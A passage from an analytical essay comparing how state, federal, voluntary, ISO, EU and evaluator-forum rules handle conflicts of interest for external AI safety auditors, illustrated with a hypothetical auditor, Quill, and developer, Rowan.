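Immunity from lawsuits might change the decision of the auditor in the earlier example, which sells no advice. Reporting a problem had an expected cost of $1 million, while silence carried a 10% chance of a $20 million loss, or an expected cost of $2 million. If $12 million of that loss would have come from lawsuits, immunity reduces the loss to $8 million and the expected cost of silence to $0.8 million. Silence then costs less than reporting, unless the threat of losing the licence makes up the difference. Without immunity, however,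 some capable auditors might refuse work that could expose them to billions of dollars in claims.

### The White House accord

The accord that President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls, and an independent board committee oversees everyone's reports. The committee should help because an auditor can take a complaint to directors instead of to the managers whose work it is criticising.

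The accord does not define who qualifies as an external auditor, and it also has the gaps on independence and conflicts that Desai criticised. Rowan could hire Quill and honour the commitment as written, despite the preparation work and the leases. It could also have Quill examine only a narrow set of controls, leaving out those most likely to fail.

In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), an auditor at A-LIGN, which assesses technology companies, also calls for rules for auditors. The auditor argues that a credible market keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Desai and the A-LIGN auditor both come from firms that might gain from such rules, but the argument is sound because developers could otherwise choose a lenient auditor.

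*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. They may therefore choose their auditors before they settle the standards. Nothing in the accord prevents an auditor hired in December from advising on the criteria it will later apply.

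### Certifiers and official assessors

The clearest bans on selling help with audit preparation come from older rules that were not written for frontier AI. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars certifiers and the companies they control from providing management system consultancy. ISO/IEC 42006 builds on that standard for certifiers that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, so those certifiers may not sell help with designing an AI management system.

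If Quill were an accredited certifier of management systems, it would have to give up its preparation business, even for clients it never audited. It could still run general training courses and explain what a standard means, because the definition of consultancy excludes advice that isn't tailored to a client. The leases are not management system consultancy, but Quill would have to consider whether they threatened its impartiality and deal with any threat it found. Whether it could keep them would depend partly on its own judgement and partly on its accreditor's.

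These rules apply only to certifiers that want accreditation, and ISO/IEC 42006 covers only audits against ISO/IEC 42001. Quill could avoid both by selling unaccredited certificates for its own standard.

The EU's AI Act has a similar ban for notified bodies, the organisations that governments designate to assess certain high-risk AI systems before sale. Under Article 31, neither a notified body nor its senior managers and assessors may be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. They also may not do any work, including consultancy, that might conflict with their independent judgement. Notified bodies must also be independent of the provider's competitors, which most of the American rules do not explicitly require.

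If Rowan sold a face recognition system that needed a notified body's approval, Quill could not both help design its safeguards and assess it. Quill might be able to keep the leases, depending on whether they were enough to influence its judgement. The Act lets providers of many high-risk systems assess those systems themselves, without a notified body. Notified bodies also do not assess general-purpose models as such, so the EU's strict rule would not apply to an audit of Rowan's frontier models.

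### AEF-1

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. Two of these conditions are that the developer did not exercise "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator and that the evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest. The standard includes a checklist that evaluators fill in.

Bak-Coleman compares these conditions with conflict-of-interest policies in medicine and science and finds several gaps. One is that the employment question covers only jobs that people working on the evaluation currently hold with the developer or a direct competitor, whereas the journal PNAS asks its authors about interests from the previous 48 months.

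Three cases illustrate the gap. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, the answer to the employment question was "No" even though one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. A co-author of Transluce's evaluation of GPT-4o had previously consulted for OpenAI. A report evaluating OpenAI credited a METR staff member who had recently left OpenAI, but the report's checklist did not mention the earlier job.

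METR disclosed the job talks itself, and its disclosures are Bak-Coleman's source. This counts partly in AEF-1's favour, because its general duty to disclose conflicts can bring out facts that the specific questions miss. But an evaluator who discloses a conflict can still take part. In a covered audit in California, the same person would have to stop negotiating or leave the team.

Another gap in AEF-1 is that its rule against control mentions only the developer under evaluation, not competitors, although an evaluator must disclose a competitor's shareholding. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, had invested in Goodfire in 2025. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but if it did, AEF-1 would not expressly forbid Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. American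 heart associations are stricter with the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

Bak-Coleman also gives the hypothetical example of an evaluator who gives his shares in a developer to his sister, who runs the company, and then evaluates the company. No specific question in the checklist would reveal this. Bak-Coleman published these criticisms on 3 December 2026 in response to people involved with the Forum, who had answered his first article by directing him to AEF-1.

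Under AEF-1, Quill would probably have to disclose its preparation work and the leases. It could still call its evaluation independent unless Rowan's payments amounted to financial control, and it is unclear how large the payments would have to be.

### Quill under each rule

The table shows how each set of rules would treat Quill if those rules applied to Rowan's audit. "Allows" means only that the rules do not expressly prohibit something.

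| Rule | Auditing after selling preparation | Auditing while advising on leases | Auditing against its own standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Unclear | Unclear, but probably allows | Allows |
| California AB 1405 | Forbids, if Quill materially designed what it audits | Forbids, if the income would reasonably be expected to impair independence | Allows, but auditors must use widely recognised standards where suitable ones exist |
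| AB 1405 for licensed accountants | Depends on professional rules | Depends on professional rules | Same as for other auditors |
| Federal draft | Unclear until there are regulations | Unclear until there are regulations | Allows, if the director approves Quill's methods |
| White House accord | Allows | Allows | Allows, but the developers plan to set standards together |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 42006 | Forbids | Unclear; depends on the threat to impartiality | ISO/IEC 17021-1 allows; ISO/IEC 42006 covers only ISO/IEC 42001 |
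| EU AI Act | Forbids | Unclear; depends on the threat to independent judgement | Allows notified bodies to help write standards |
| AEF-1 | Allows with disclosure, short of financial control | Allows with disclosure, short of financial control | Allows |

The rules are stricter about self-review than about economic dependence. Three of them forbid Quill to audit the procedure it drafted, but none bans the leases outright, even though they are worth twice as much as the preparation. Legislators may find self-review easier to define, because they can ask whether an auditor designed what it is auditing. It is harder to decide how much unrelated income is too much without choosing a number.

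Quill could also try to avoid the bans by splitting into two sister companies, one for audits and one for advice. Illinois uses its definition of "affiliate" to calculate a developer's revenue, not to decide what counts as an auditor's financial interest. California's self-review clause refers to the auditor's own work and does not mention sister companies. A Californian regulator could still object that common ownership was a relationship likely to impair independence. Certifiers face a more explicit rule, the two-year wait.

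### Who writes the criteria

None of these rules would stop Quill from writing the standard it audits against. In Illinois, the most important criteria come from the frontier AI framework that each large developer writes for itself. The auditor checks, among other things, that the developer follows its framework. If Rowan's framework requires a yearly test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the auditor can confirm that Rowan ran the test, but the Act does not clearly require the auditor to judge whether once a year is enough.

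The framework must also explain how Rowan incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. This gives Quill a commercial reason to get its standard accepted as best practice. If Rowan adopts the standard in its framework, Quill could sell Rowan the preparation and then bid for the audit, though it is unclear whether the rule on financial interests would allow this.

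California's requirement to use widely recognised standards might stop Quill from relying on a standard that nobody else accepts. But a standard could become widely recognised through good marketing. Registered auditors must tell the state which standards they apply, and the state publishes this, so Rowan's customers could at least find out that Quill was using its own standard.

SB 813, another Californian measure, provides for working groups on standards for verification organisations. A group could stop Quill from setting the criteria alone. But if most of its members came from developers and firms hoping to sell verification, it would have the same weakness as the European standards committee on which companies and consultancies held 55% of the seats.

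The federal draft requires the most outside review of a verifier's criteria. Each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the director could license the verifier only after finding every part of its plan adequate. Panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks could advise the director. If Quill proposed a test for dangerous biological knowledge that was easy to pass, a panel of biologists could recommend refusing the licence.

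The director would need enough technical staff to keep spotting weak tests as models changed. Verifiers could also use different criteria. The draft lets developers choose their verifier, so if the director licensed two and one had easier tests, Rowan could choose that one.
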